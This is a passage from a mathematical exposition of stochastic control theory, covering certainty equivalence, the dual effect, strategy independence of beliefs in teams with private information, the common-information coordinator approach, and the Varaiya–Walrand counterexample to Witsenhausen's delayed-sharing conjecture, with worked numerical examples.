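The controller cannot influence the second part. The remaining problem has a fully observed state, $m_t$, and its solution is $U_t = -K_t m_t$, with the same matrix $K_t$ that would be optimal if the controller could observe $X_t$. An engineer can compute $K_t$ without knowing the noise levels and design the Kalman filter without knowing $Q$ and $R$.

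In one dimension, let $X_{t+1} = X_t + U_t + W_t$, and suppose the controller has one decision to make, at a cost of $U_t^2 + X_{t+1}^2$. The expected cost of an action $u$ is

$$u^2 + (m_t + u)^2 + \Sigma_t + \operatorname{var}(W_t),$$

which is smallest at $u = -m_t/2$. If the estimate is 3, the best action is $-1.5$ whether the variance is 0.1 or 10. The uncertainty raises the cost without changing the action. Later variances do not depend on the action either. If the current variance is 1, both noises have variance 1, and the sensor measures the state directly, the variance after the next reading is 2/3, however hard the controller pushes.

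Derpich and Yüksel note that certainty equivalence does not require Gaussian noise, although without it the conditional mean is generally not a linear function of the readings. The subtraction argument relies on the system being linear, and splitting the cost relies on the cost being quadratic.

### When actions change the quality of the estimate

An action has a dual effect if it affects both the state and the accuracy of later estimates. Dual effects are compatible with strategy independence, which allows the belief to depend on the actions.

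The machine's "test" has such an effect, because it makes the next reading more accurate. Suppose there are two decisions to make and the first reading is 0. The expected cost of the second decision is 0.308 if the controller continues and 0.281 if it tests, so the test is worth up to 0.027. An ordinary reading is worth nothing here, because the belief will be at most 0.584 and the controller will continue whatever the reading is. A test that gives a 1 raises the belief to 0.870, which is high enough to justify a repair. If the first reading is 1, the controller should repair at once, even if the test is free.

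Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson (2026), in *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*, study a model that isolates the dual effect. An unknown constant $\theta$ has a Gaussian prior with mean $m$ and variance $P$. The controller chooses an input $u$ and observes $y = \theta u + e$, where $e$ is Gaussian noise with variance 1. The belief stays Gaussian, and its variance after the observation is

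$$P' = \frac{P}{1 + P u^2}.$$

A larger input gives a better estimate, and an input of zero gives no information. Suppose the controller should keep $u$ close to $\theta$, and each step has cost $(u - \theta)^2$. The expected cost of a step is $(u - m)^2 + P$, so the certainty-equivalent input is $u = m$. This input is optimal for the last decision, which then has expected cost $P'$.

With two decisions, $m = 0$ and $P = 4$, the total expected cost of a first input $u$ is

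$$u^2 + 4 + \frac{4}{1 + 4u^2}.$$

The certainty-equivalent input, $u = 0$, gives the controller no information and results in a total cost of 8. An input of about 0.87 in either direction adds 0.75 to the first step's cost but reduces the variance from 4 to 1, for a total cost of 5.75. So one-way separation holds, with the optimal input depending only on $m$ and $P$, but certainty equivalence fails.

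Here $u = 0$ is a local maximum of the cost, so a small move in either direction lowers it. *Learning and Control Beyond Linearity* (2026) proves that the LQG control law can also locally maximise the cost in linear systems with quadratic costs if the readings depend on the product of state and action. The optimal law is then generally not an affine function of the estimate.

Actions can also make the estimate worse. Yüksel gives the example of a controller that sends commands over an unreliable channel and does not learn whether they arrive. If a command $u$ arrives with probability 1/2 and shifts the state by $u$, it adds $u^2/4$ to the variance of the state before the next reading, so a larger command makes the controller's estimate less certain.

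A dual effect does not always rule out certainty equivalence. Wang and colleagues look at a single decision and ask for which future costs $J(m, P)$ the certainty-equivalent input remains optimal because the expected future cost does not depend on the input. They find that $J$ must satisfy a heat equation, which in this notation is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial P} = \frac{1}{2} \frac{\partial^2 J}{\partial m^2}.$$

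For example, the function $J = m^2 + P$ is the expected value of $\theta^2$, and learning about $\theta$ does not change it on average. Information has no value when $\theta$ determines the future cost and no later decision can alter that cost.

In 1974 Bar-Shalom and Tse studied systems with linear dynamics, quadratic costs and possibly nonlinear sensors. Their theorem was that certainty equivalence holds for all weights in the cost if and only if the actions do not affect the error covariance. The "if" part stands, but Derpich and Yüksel found an error in the proof of the "only if" part and constructed a counterexample.

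In their counterexample the state is a single number, initially Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The sensor gives no information at time 1, and at time 2 it reports only the state's sign. The estimate at time 1 is 0, so the certainty-equivalent action is 0. There is a dual effect because the action changes how informative the report is. A very large action would make the sign almost predictable, so the report would add little information. An action of 0 makes both signs equally likely, which makes the report most informative. If the state at time 2 has variance 2, the report then reduces the variance to about 0.73. Certainty equivalence holds despite the dual effect because the same action is best for both control and learning.

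## Why private information makes the common belief depend on strategies

A single controller with perfect recall has a record of every observation and action, but when several controllers hold private information, none of them has such a record. Their shared information may include an action but not the data that led to it, so what they can infer about those data from the action depends on the strategy used to choose it.

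### A private bit and a public action

The smallest example has two agents and one random bit. Agent 1 privately sees $X$, which is 0 or 1 with probability 1/2 each, then takes an action $U$, also 0 or 1. Agent 2 sees only $U$, so the common information after the action is $U$.

Suppose agent 1 plays $U = 1$. If its law is to copy the bit, $X$ must be 1. If its law is to play 1 always, the action carries no information and the probability that $X = 1$ is still 1/2. If its law is to play 1 when $X = 1$ and choose between 0 and 1 by a fair coin toss when $X = 0$, then $U = 1$ is twice as likely when $X = 1$ as when $X = 0$, so the probability that $X = 1$ is 2/3.

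| Agent 1's law | Probability of $U = 1$ | Belief in $X = 1$ after $U = 1$ | Belief in $X = 1$ after $U = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy $X$ | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| Always play 1 | 1 | 1/2 | cannot occur |
| Play 1 if $X = 1$, toss a coin if $X = 0$ | 3/4 | 2/3 | 0 |

Under all three laws, agent 1 plays 1 when $X = 1$. The laws differ only in what it does when $X = 0$. So if $X = 1$, agent 1 sees and does the same thing under each law, yet agent 2 should reach three different conclusions. Agent 2 cannot see that $X$ is 1, so it has to consider what agent 1 would have done if $X$ had been 0. A single controller with perfect recall does not have this problem, because it knows the data on which it based its actions.

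### Three statements about strategy independence

Three different statements can go by the name "strategy independence". They differ in what information the belief is conditioned on:

- **A.** Given everything that all the controllers have seen and done, the belief is strategy-independent.
- **B.** Given the common information and the prescriptions used so far, the belief is strategy-independent.
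- **C.** Given the common information alone, the belief is strategy-independent.

A prescription is the function $\gamma_t^i = g_t^i(\cdot, c_t)$ obtained by fixing the common information $c_t$ in controller $i$'s control law $g_t^i$. It gives the controller's action for each value of its private information.

Statement A is the classical theorem applied to the controllers' pooled record. In the example, this record is $(X, U)$, which contains the bit, so the belief is the same under every law. The result is of limited use for control because no controller has the pooled record when it must act.

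Statement B extends the theorem to teams. Nayyar and colleagues observed in 2012 that controllers cannot accurately predict each other's actions, but can know exactly how each of them maps its private information to an action, given the current common information. Suppose both agents see a public coin toss before agent 1 acts, and consider two strategies for agent 1. Under both, it copies the bit after heads. After tails, it always plays 1 under the first strategy and uses the third law in the table under the second. If the coin shows heads and agent 1 plays 1, the belief in $X = 1$ is 1 under both strategies, because both prescribe copying and their different plans for tails do not matter. If the coin shows tails, the prescriptions differ, and the belief after $U = 1$ is 1/2 under the first strategy and 2/3 under the second.

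So the belief depends on what the current prescription assigns to other values of the private information, but not on what a strategy would have prescribed after other common information. The general proof of statement B treats the prescriptions as the actions of a fictitious coordinator who sees only the common information.

Statement C is false in general, as the table shows. Where it does hold, it says that for any strategies $g$ and $g'$ under which $c_t$ can occur,

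$$\mathbb{P}^{g}(x_t, p_t^1, \dots, p_t^n \mid c_t) = \mathbb{P}^{g'}(x_t, p_t^1, \dots, p_t^n \mid c_t).$$

Even then, $c_t$ need not be equally likely under both strategies, as *Messaging Strategies for Incentivizing Agents in Dynamic Systems* (2025) points out.

The three statements are easy to confuse because they coincide for a single controller with perfect recall. The controller's whole record is common information, so it has no private information and a prescription is just an action.

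### The factor that no longer cancels

In the proof for one controller, the factor $g_t(u_t \mid i_t)$ cancelled because it was the same for every possible state.

Now suppose there are two controllers whose actions become public. Let $\pi_t(x, p^1, p^2)$ be the common-information belief before they act. If any randomisation by one controller is independent of the other's, the belief about the same quantities after actions $u^1$ and $u^2$ is

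$$\frac{g_t^1(u^1 \mid p^1, c_t)\; g_t^2(u^2 \mid p^2, c_t)\; \pi_t(x, p^1, p^2)}{\sum_{x', q^1, q^2} g_t^1(u^1 \mid q^1, c_t)\; g_t^2(u^2 \mid q^2, c_t)\; \pi_t(x', q^1, q^2)}.$$

The factor $g_t^1(u^1 \mid p^1, c_t)$ depends on $p^1$, which is one of the unknowns. It therefore takes different values in different terms of the sum and cannot be taken outside. In the example, let $\beta$ be the probability that agent 1 plays 1 when $X = 0$, and suppose it always plays 1 when $X = 1$. The formula then gives

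$$\mathbb{P}(X = 1 \mid U = 1) = \frac{1 \times \tfrac12}{1 \times \tfrac12 + \beta \times \tfrac12} = \frac{1}{1 + \beta},$$

which is 1, 1/2 and 2/3 for $\beta = 0$, 1 and 1/2.

*Nash Equilibria for Stochastic Games with Asymmetric Information* carries out the calculation for deterministic laws, where the factor is 1 if the prescription maps the private information to the recorded action and 0 otherwise. Seeing an action therefore rules out every value of the private information that would have led to a different action. The remaining steps of the update use only the known dynamics, the sensor probabilities and the fixed rules for what becomes public, so the strategy affects the new belief only through the prescriptions.

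Anyone with only the common information is in a similar position to the machine's controller after it forgot its first reading, except that another controller has the missing data in its memory.

The factor cancels if the laws do not depend on private information, since it is then the same for every value of $p^1$ and $p^2$. It also cancels if the common information includes the data on which each action was based. *Joint Communication-Control Strategy Optimization with Partially Nested Information Structures* uses this fact in its proof. Once the common information fixes both an action and the information that led to it, two strategies that reach the same common information no longer differ at that step. In the example, announcing $X$ together with $U$ would be enough.

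Hiding the actions does not restore strategy independence. Suppose agent 2 sees only a noisy reading of $U$ that is right with probability 0.8. After a reading of 1, its belief that $X = 1$ is 0.8 if agent 1 copies the bit, 0.5 if agent 1 always plays 1, and about 0.615 if agent 1 uses the third law. Even when agent 2 sees nothing, its belief about the future can depend on the law. If the next state equals $U$, it will be 1 with probability 1/2 under the first law, 1 under the second, and 3/4 under the third.

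### What each controller can say about its own strategy

A weaker form of strategy independence holds for individual controllers. Tavafoghi and colleagues prove that if a controller has perfect recall and the others' strategies are fixed, its belief about the state and the others' private information does not depend on its own strategy. The controller knows its own information $I_t^i$, so the factor $g_t^i(u^i \mid I_t^i)$ is constant and cancels. The factors for the other controllers remain because the controller does not know their private information.

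Agent 2's belief about $X$ thus depends on agent 1's law but not on agent 2's own law. *Dynamic Games among Teams with Delayed Intra-Team Information Sharing* (2021) describes the same property for competing teams. Each team has a coordinator with full recall who chooses the team's prescriptions, and the coordinator's belief about the other teams' private information does not depend on its own strategy.

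This result does not give the controllers a common belief that they can compute before choosing their strategies. Tavafoghi and colleagues note that the controllers' beliefs are correlated in a way that depends on the whole team's past strategy. A dynamic program working backwards from the last decision would have to allow for every possible correlation, and Tavafoghi and colleagues consider this intractable.

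### Signalling

Agent 1 signals when it copies the bit, because agent 2 can then infer $X$ from agent 1's action. Agent 1 signals partially under the third law and not at all when it always plays 1.

Suppose the agents are a team, and agent 2 guesses $X$ after seeing $U$. A wrong guess costs the team 1, playing 0 costs 0.4, and playing 1 costs nothing. If agent 1 copies the bit, agent 2 always guesses correctly and the expected cost is 0.2. If agent 1 always plays 1, agent 2 is wrong half the time and the expected cost is 0.5. The third law has an expected cost of 0.35, with 0.1 for the action and 0.25 for wrong guesses. Copying is the best of the three, even though playing 0 has no benefit except to inform agent 2. If playing 0 cost 1.2 instead, signalling would no longer be worthwhile, because copying would cost 0.6 and always playing 1 would still cost 0.5.

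An action works as a signal only if the receiver knows the law that produced it. If agent 1 plays the opposite of the bit while agent 2 expects a copy, every guess will be wrong. The agents therefore have to choose their laws together, and improving one law at a time can fail to find the best pair. Suppose again that playing 0 adds 0.4 to the cost, and that agent 1 always plays 1 and agent 2 always guesses 1. If only agent 1 switches to copying the bit, the cost rises from 0.5 to 0.7. If only agent 2 changes its rule, the cost stays at 0.5. Neither agent can lower the cost alone, but together they could reduce it to 0.2. Mahajan and Mannan call such a pair of strategies person-by-person optimal and warn that it can be arbitrarily worse than the best joint strategy.

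Signalling also changes which strategies are optimal in linear problems. Tavafoghi and colleagues recall that Witsenhausen found a simple team problem with Gaussian noise and quadratic costs in which linear strategies are suboptimal, whereas a linear strategy is optimal in the LQG problem with one controller.

Ouyang, Tavafoghi and Teneketzis (2015), in *Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information*, define signalling more narrowly, requiring that the revealed information be relevant to other agents, who then use it in later decisions. The relevance may be indirect. If $X$ affects agent 1's future costs but not agent 2's, agent 2 can still use it to predict what agent 1 will do. Agent 1 need not intend to inform anyone, since it may copy the bit only because that is its own best action.

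If $X$ affects no cost or decision after the action, there is no signalling in this narrower sense, even though the belief about $X$ still depends on agent 1's law. The strategy's effect on beliefs matters for control only when those beliefs are about quantities that bear on later costs or decisions.

### How the result is attributed

The phrase "strategy independence of the common-information belief" accurately describes Kumar and Varaiya's theorem only when the common information is the full record. Tavafoghi and colleagues cite the textbook for the one-controller property and state that this property does not hold in general with many agents.

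*Nash Equilibria for Stochastic Games with Asymmetric Information* cites the textbook for games in which the players share all observations and actions immediately, and again in the proof for games in which they share them one step later. With the one-step delay, all the information the players used to choose their previous actions is now public, so the textbook theorem gives the belief about the previous state. The known dynamics and sensor probabilities then determine the rest of the common belief.

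For its general model, the same paper assumes statement C, calls it the most restrictive assumption in the analysis, and describes it as only "somewhat related" to one-way separation. Kartik and Nayyar (2019), in *Upper and Lower Values in Zero-sum Stochastic Games with Asymmetric Information*, say that it holds only for certain classes of information structures, and they drop it to make their model more widely applicable. Liu, You and Zhang (2026), in *Principled Learning-to-Communicate with Quasi-Classical Information Structures*, call it SI-CIB, short for "strategy-independent common-information-based beliefs". They treat it as a condition that only some problems satisfy, and credit it to the work on games by Nayyar and coauthors.

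Statement B, the version for teams, also came later than the textbook. In their 2011 paper on delayed sharing, Nayyar and colleagues proved that the coordinator's new belief is a fixed function of the old belief, the prescriptions and the new common information, whatever the coordinator's strategy. For a team with private information, this result is the closest counterpart of Kumar and Varaiya's theorem, with prescriptions in place of actions.

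## How a coordinator restores the result for teams

The theorem for teams treats prescriptions as the actions of a fictitious coordinator, who sees only the common information and chooses every controller's prescription at each step. The controllers only apply their prescriptions, so the team's problem becomes one with a single decision-maker and perfect recall, which the classical theorem covers.

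Mahajan, Nayyar and Teneketzis presented a preliminary version of this method, the common-information approach, at a conference in 2008. In 2011 Nayyar and colleagues applied it to controllers that share all their data after a fixed delay. In 2013 they published a more general version in a journal, for what they call partial history sharing. Mahajan and Mannan list earlier uses of the idea for particular information structures, the oldest from 1978.

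### From a team to a single decision-maker

Mahajan and Mannan count information as common only if every controller knows it now and will still know it at all later times. Information that any controller will later forget is private, even if everyone knows it now.

At time $t$ the coordinator chooses

$$(\gamma_t^1, \dots, \gamma_t^n) = \psi_t(c_t, \gamma_{1:t-1}),$$

and controller $i$ takes the action $u_t^i = \gamma_t^i(p_t^i)$. The functions $\psi_t$ for all times make up the coordinator's strategy $\psi$.

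Every team strategy has a matching coordinator strategy with the same expected cost. If the team uses control laws $g$, the coordinator can choose $\gamma_t^i = g_t^i(\cdot, c_t)$. When both systems have the same initial state and noise values, their first observations are the same, so their first actions are the same, and so are the next state and everything the controllers share or store. By induction, the states, actions and costs are identical up to time $T$. This holds for every initial state and all noise values, so the expected costs are equal.

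Conversely, any coordinator strategy $\psi$ can be turned into a strategy for the team. Every controller knows $c_1$, so it can compute $\gamma_1 = \psi_1(c_1)$. At time 2 it knows $c_2$ and $\gamma_1$, so it can compute $\gamma_2 = \psi_2(c_2, \gamma_1)$, and so on. Since $c_t$ contains all earlier common information, each controller can recover all the prescriptions up to time $t$ from $c_t$ alone. Applying its own prescription to its private information gives it an ordinary control law, and the side-by-side comparison again shows that the costs agree. An optimal coordinator strategy therefore yields a strategy that is optimal for the whole team, not just one that no controller can improve alone.

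This reformulation can simplify even a single-step problem. Nayyar and colleagues consider two controllers that share one binary observation and each have one private binary observation and two actions. A control law has four possible inputs, so each controller has 16 laws and the team has 256 pairs to compare. The coordinator knows the shared observation, so it compares only 16 pairs of prescriptions for each of that observation's two values, or 32 in all.

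### The belief update and its proof

The coordinator knows neither the state of the system nor the private information. Together these form the hidden state of its problem,

$$S_t = (X_t, P_t^1, \dots, P_t^n).$$

The state $X_t$ alone would not be enough, because the actions a prescription produces depend on the private information. Nayyar (2011), in *Sequential Decision Making in Decentralized Systems*, checks that $S_t$ has the properties Witsenhausen required of a state. Together with the prescriptions and the new noises, $S_t$ determines the next hidden state, the data that become common, and the current cost.

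Let $z_{t+1}$ be the data that become common after the actions at time $t$, so that $c_{t+1} = (c_t, z_{t+1})$. Let $\gamma_t(s)$ be the list of actions $\gamma_t^i(p^i)$ that the controllers take when the hidden state is $s$. Let $K_t(s', z \mid s, u)$ be the probability that hidden state $s$ and actions $u$ lead to the next hidden state $s'$ and new common data $z$. This probability depends only on the dynamics, the sensors and the rules for sharing, not on anyone's strategy.

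The coordinator's belief is $\pi_t(s) = \mathbb{P}^\psi(S_t = s \mid c_t, \gamma_{1:t-1})$, and its update is

$$\pi_{t+1}(s') = \frac{\sum_s K_t(s', z_{t+1} \mid s, \gamma_t(s))\, \pi_t(s)}{\sum_{s''} \sum_s K_t(s'', z_{t+1} \mid s, \gamma_t(s))\, \pi_t(s)}.$$

The coordinator's belief updates as $\pi_{t+1} = F(\pi_t, \gamma_t, z_{t+1})$. This has the same form as the filter for one controller, with the prescriptions $\gamma_t$ in place of the action and the new common data $z_{t+1}$ in place of the reading.

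The proof is again by induction. At time 1 no prescription has taken effect, so the belief is the same under every $\psi$. Suppose that $\pi_t$ is the same under every $\psi$ that can produce $c_t$ and $\gamma_{1:t-1}$. The coordinator chooses $\gamma_t$ using only these data and possibly an independent coin toss, so $\gamma_t$ is independent of $S_t$ given these data. The joint probability of $s'$ and $z_{t+1}$ is therefore the numerator above, and dividing it by its sum over all next hidden states gives $\pi_{t+1}$. Neither $K_t$ nor $\pi_t$ depends on $\psi$, so $\pi_{t+1}$ does not either.

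The factor $g_t^i(u^i \mid p^i, c_t)$, which did not cancel when we conditioned on the common information alone, is now part of $K_t$, where the prescriptions determine which values of the private information are compatible with the actions that became public. It causes no difficulty there because the coordinator knows its own prescriptions, just as the machine's controller knows whether it chose a repair.

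Mahajan and Mannan's two devices illustrate the update. A device with an empty buffer cannot send, so there are only two prescriptions, "send if you have a packet" and "wait". Suppose that device 1 has a packet with probability 0.3 and stays silent. If its prescription was to send, its buffer must have been empty, so it has a packet at the next step only if one arrives, which has probability 0.3. If its prescription was to wait, the silence carries no information, and the probability that it has a packet at the next step rises to $0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.51$.

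### The dynamic program

The argument for one controller now carries over, and the dynamic program is

$$V_t(\pi) = \min_{\gamma} \Big\{ \sum_s \pi(s)\, c_t(x, \gamma(s)) + \mathbb{E}\big[V_{t+1}(F(\pi, \gamma, Z_{t+1}))\big] \Big\}, \qquad V_{T+1} = 0,$$

where $x$ is the system state contained in $s$, and $Z_{t+1}$ has the distribution implied by $\pi$ and $\gamma$. Nayyar, whose thesis committee included Varaiya, cites Kumar and Varaiya's textbook for the step from a controlled Markov process to a dynamic program.

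The best prescriptions depend on the past only through $\pi_t$. Controller $i$ can therefore act optimally using only its private information $p_t^i$ and the common belief $\pi_t$, with a control law of the form $u_t^i = \hat g_t^i(p_t^i, \pi_t)$.

We could not prove this result by improving one controller at a time. If controller 2 follows an arbitrary law that uses the whole common record, controller 1 may need the whole record too, to predict controller 2's actions. Nayyar and colleagues avoid this problem by having a coordinator choose all the controllers' prescriptions together.

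### Why the whole function must be chosen at once

Suppose that in the private-bit example the team loses 0.2 if agent 1 plays 1. Agent 2 then guesses $X$ from agent 1's action, and the team gains 1 if the guess is right.

Agent 2 has no private information, so its prescription is just a guess. If the common belief in $X = 1$ is $b$, the best guess earns $\max(b, 1-b)$ on average. Agent 1 has four deterministic prescriptions.

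| Agent 1's prescription | Expected cost of playing 1 | Probability of a correct guess | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always play 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Copy $X$ | 0.1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Play the opposite of $X$ | 0.1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Always play 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

Playing 1 lowers the immediate payoff, so if we judged each action by that payoff alone, we would choose 0 for both values of $X$ and earn 0.5. Copying the bit earns 0.9 because agent 2 can then infer $X$ from the action.

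The best action for one value of $X$ depends on what agent 1 would do for the other. When $X = 1$, agent 1 should play 1 if its prescription for $X = 0$ is to play 0, and should play 0 otherwise. So the coordinator cannot find the best action separately for each value and has to compare whole functions.

The best function also depends on the belief. If $X = 1$ has initial probability $b$, copying earns $1 - 0.2b$ and playing the opposite earns $0.8 + 0.2b$. The optimal payoff is the larger of the two, because at least one of them always does as well as any constant action. At $b = 0.9$, copying earns 0.82, always playing 0 earns 0.9, and playing the opposite earns 0.98. The team does best by playing action 1, which carries a penalty of 0.2, when $X$ takes its less likely value.

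*The Common-Information Approach to Decentralized Stochastic Control* (Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis, 2014) solves a larger problem of this kind. At each step, a sensor observes the state of a plant and sends one of finitely many symbols to a controller, which then acts on the plant. The symbols serve only to inform the controller, and they are the common information. The sensor's prescription is a code that assigns a symbol to each possible state. The controller has no private information, so the coordinator chooses its action directly. In the dynamic program, the coordinator therefore chooses a code and an action together, based on the belief about the plant's state.

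### How the controllers manage without a coordinator

The team solves the dynamic program in advance and gives every controller the resulting rule, which assigns a set of prescriptions to each belief. Each controller also keeps a copy of the current belief. At every step it does the following:

1. It looks up the prescriptions for the whole team.
2. It applies its own prescription to its private information and acts.
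3. When the new common data arrive, it uses them and all the prescriptions to update the belief.

All the controllers start with the same belief and make the same calculation from the same data, so their copies of the belief always agree. They need no communication beyond the sharing already in the model.

A controller must leave its private information out of this calculation, even though using that information could give it a more accurate belief. In the example, agent 1 knows $X$, but it has to keep track of the common belief because agent 2's guess depends on it. The controllers also need a shared rule for breaking ties, such as the tie between copying and playing the opposite at $b = 0.5$. The method relies on every controller following its prescription, which a player in a game may have reason not to do.

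Mahajan and Mannan calculate the best strategy for the two devices with the same figures as for one device, including a cost of 0.4 per attempt. Both devices wait if the last attempt was one or two steps ago and found the channel busy. Otherwise, the device that is more likely to have a packet sends if it has one, and the other waits. A device that has just had its turn is less likely to have a packet, so the devices alternate, except that a device whose attempt failed is the next to try. If an attempt costs only 0.1, the best strategy sometimes lets both devices send and risk a collision.

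### The price of choosing functions

A controller with $|\mathcal U|$ actions and $|\mathcal P|$ possible values of its private information has $|\mathcal U|^{|\mathcal P|}$ prescriptions. The team's number of choices is the product of these numbers over all controllers. A controller with two actions has four prescriptions if its private information is one bit, and $2^{1024}$, a number with 309 digits, if it is ten binary readings.

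The value function is also harder to compute than for a fully observed system, because its argument is a belief. Beliefs form a continuous space even if there are finitely many states, actions and observations. In the private-bit example this space is the interval from 0 to 1, and the optimal payoff consists of two straight lines. Nayyar shows that in general the minimum cost is concave and piecewise linear, as in a problem with one controller, so algorithms for that problem also apply here. But the belief covers everyone's private information as well as the state, which can make the belief much larger.

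The coordinator can still need much less computation than a direct search. Nayyar and colleagues describe a problem with two controllers, two stages and only binary variables, which has $2^{40}$ strategies, over a trillion. At the second stage, the coordinator evaluates 256 new pairs of prescriptions for each combination of four common-information values and 16 earlier pairs of prescriptions. This takes $2^{14} = 16{,}384$ evaluations, and the first stage adds 32.

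Witsenhausen's 1973 method also breaks a team problem into stages, but at each stage a designer chooses complete control laws, which depend on both the common and the private information. If a controller has two actions, ten common bits and one private bit, the designer chooses among $2^{2048}$ laws, while the coordinator chooses among four prescriptions. However, the coordinator must solve its smaller problem for every belief that can arise.

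### How the information must evolve

In the partial-history-sharing model, a protocol set in advance determines which data each controller sends to the shared memory after acting and which it keeps in its private memory. Nayyar and colleagues show that the model covers several common arrangements.

| What the controllers share | Common information | Private information |
|---|---|---|
| Everything after $k$ steps | All data at least $k$ steps old | The controller's own more recent data |
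| Everything once every $k$ steps | All data up to the last exchange | The controller's own data since then |
| Actions only | All past actions | All of the controller's own observations |
| Nothing | None | Whatever the controller itself remembers |

As in the model with one controller, the initial state and all noises are independent. The shared memory must also never lose anything, so that the coordinator has perfect recall. Suppose, as before, that agent 1 copies the bit after a public coin toss shows heads. After tails, it always plays 1 under the first strategy. Under the second, it plays 1 if $X = 1$ and tosses its own coin if $X = 0$. If the public toss shows heads and agent 1 plays 1, the belief in $X = 1$ is 1 under both strategies. But if everyone then forgets how the public coin landed, the belief becomes 2/3 under the first strategy and 0.8 under the second, because it now depends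 on what agent 1 would have done after tails.

A controller's private memory may depend on its own data but not on the shared memory. Otherwise $S_t$ would not be enough to predict the next hidden state, and the coordinator would have to add the whole shared memory to $S_t$. The hidden state could then grow at every step. Controllers may still choose what to remember, because Nayyar and colleagues show that the model can treat that choice as part of the action.

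If the problem has no final time, the private information must also stay within a fixed set of possible values. This condition fails when controllers share only their actions, because each controller's private observations accumulate. The two devices have the same difficulty at first, since each stores all its past buffer contents. Mahajan and Mannan resolve it by showing that, if packets arrive independently at the two devices, each device needs only its current buffer content and the common information. Without independence, this simplification fails, and they cannot identify a dynamic program for the problem with no final time.

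The coordinator's program is the classical one when controllers share everything immediately. If they share nothing, the coordinator learns nothing as the system runs, so its prescriptions are complete control laws, as in Witsenhausen's method. Nayyar proves that a coordinator can solve any problem with finitely many decisions and finitely many possible values for each quantity, if the order of decisions is fixed. In this general case, the coordinator's belief covers all the random inputs and every past action, so it grows with each decision. With partial history sharing, the coordinator can instead use a belief about the much smaller hidden state $S_t$.

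## Delayed sharing: where a conjectured separation held and failed

The coordinator's belief covers every controller's private information as well as the state, and updating it requires the prescriptions. Witsenhausen proposed a simpler approach in 1971, decades before the coordinator's problem appeared in the literature. He suggested that controllers that share all their data after a fixed delay need only a belief about a past state, and that this belief does not depend on anyone's strategy. His proposal is correct for a delay of one step but wrong for longer delays.

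### Witsenhausen's assertion

From here on, $n$ denotes the delay and no longer the number of controllers. Under $n$-step delayed sharing, each controller learns the others' observations and actions $n$ steps late and has perfect recall. At time $t$ the common information and controller $i$'s private information are

$$C_t = (Y_{1:t-n},\, U_{1:t-n}), \qquad P_t^i = (Y^i_{t-n+1:t},\, U^i_{t-n+1:t-1}),$$

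where $Y$ and $U$ without a superscript stand for the observations and actions of all controllers. With $n = 2$, a controller at time 10 knows everything that happened up to time 8, its own readings at times 9 and 10, and its own action at time 9.

The private information always covers the same number of steps, but the common information keeps growing. Witsenhausen asserted, without proof, that the controllers can replace it with a belief about $X_{t-n+1}$, the state that resulted from the last shared actions. There would then be an optimal strategy of the form

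$$U_t^i = g_t^i(P_t^i, \Theta_t), \qquad \Theta_t(x) = \mathbb{P}(X_{t-n+1} = x \mid C_t).$$

(Witsenhausen's own model numbers the states one step earlier, so the same state appears there as $X_{t-n}$.)

The belief $\Theta_t$ is strategy-independent for the same reason that a single controller's belief is. The common information contains everyone's complete record up to time $t-n$, including the data each shared action was based on, so the factors from the control laws cancel. Later control laws cannot affect the belief either, because $X_{t-n+1}$ comes before any action they produce. The controllers could therefore update $\Theta_t$ from newly shared data alone, without keeping track of prescriptions.

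### A delay of one step

In 1978 Varaiya and Jean Walrand proved the assertion for $n = 1$. In that case a controller's only private information is its latest reading. If the controllers' measurement noises are independent, the coordinator's belief for two controllers is

$$\Pi_t(x, y^1, y^2) = \mathbb{P}(y^1 \mid x)\, \mathbb{P}(y^2 \mid x)\, \Theta_t(x).$$

The first two factors come from the model, so anyone who knows $\Theta_t$ can compute $\Pi_t$. Conversely, summing $\Pi_t$ over the readings gives $\Theta_t$. Nayyar and colleagues use this correspondence to show that their result for delayed sharing agrees with Witsenhausen's when $n = 1$.

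The dynamic program still has to choose prescriptions, even though the belief no longer depends on past ones.

### The Varaiya–Walrand example

With a longer delay, the controllers have acted since the last shared step, and those actions depend on data that were private at the time. Varaiya and Walrand constructed a problem with two controllers, three time steps and a delay of two in which this dependence makes $\Theta_t$ inadequate. Nayyar works through it in detail.

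The initial state is $X_1 = (A, B)$, where $A$ and $B$ are jointly Gaussian with mean 0, variance 1 and covariance $-0.5$. The state then evolves as

$$X_2 = (A+B,\; 0), \qquad X_3 = (A+B,\; U_2^2), \qquad X_4 = (A+B-U_2^2-U_3^1,\; 0).$$

Controller 1 observes the first component of each state exactly, and controller 2 observes the second. The cost is $(X_4^1)^2 + (U_3^1)^2$, so the team's goal is to bring the sum $S = A+B$ close to zero while keeping $U_3^1$ small. Controller 2 can subtract an amount from $S$ at time 2 without adding to the cost. Controller 1 can subtract a further amount at time 3, but the square of that amount is added to the cost. No other action affects the cost.

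At time 2 the controllers have not yet shared anything. Controller 2 has seen $B$ and then a zero, so its action can depend only on $B$. At time 3 the readings from time 1 become common, so controller 1 knows both $A$ and $B$. It does not see $U_2^2$, which would become common only at time 4.

The solution goes backwards from the last decision. If controller 2 has subtracted $u$, controller 1 should choose $v$ to minimise $(S-u-v)^2 + v^2$. The best choice is to remove half of what is left, $v = (S-u)/2$, which makes the cost $(S-u)^2/2$. Controller 2 should therefore subtract its best estimate of $S$. Since $S$ has covariance $-0.5 + 1 = 0.5$ with $B$, that estimate is $B/2$, and the optimal laws are

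$$U_2^2 = \tfrac12 B, \qquad U_3^1 = \tfrac12\big(S - \tfrac12 B\big).$$

The variance of $S$ given $B$ is 0.75, so the expected cost is 0.375. Varaiya and Walrand showed that these laws are the only optimal ones.

Witsenhausen's form rules them out. At time 3, $A$ and $B$ are common information, so the belief $\Theta_3$ about $X_2 = (S, 0)$ assigns probability 1 to the true value of $S$. Controller 1's private readings at times 2 and 3 also equal $S$, so its action can depend only on $S$, but the optimal action also depends on $B$. The table shows three cases with the same sum.

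| $A$ | $B$ | $S$ | Controller 2 subtracts $B/2$ | Best action for controller 1 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| −1 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

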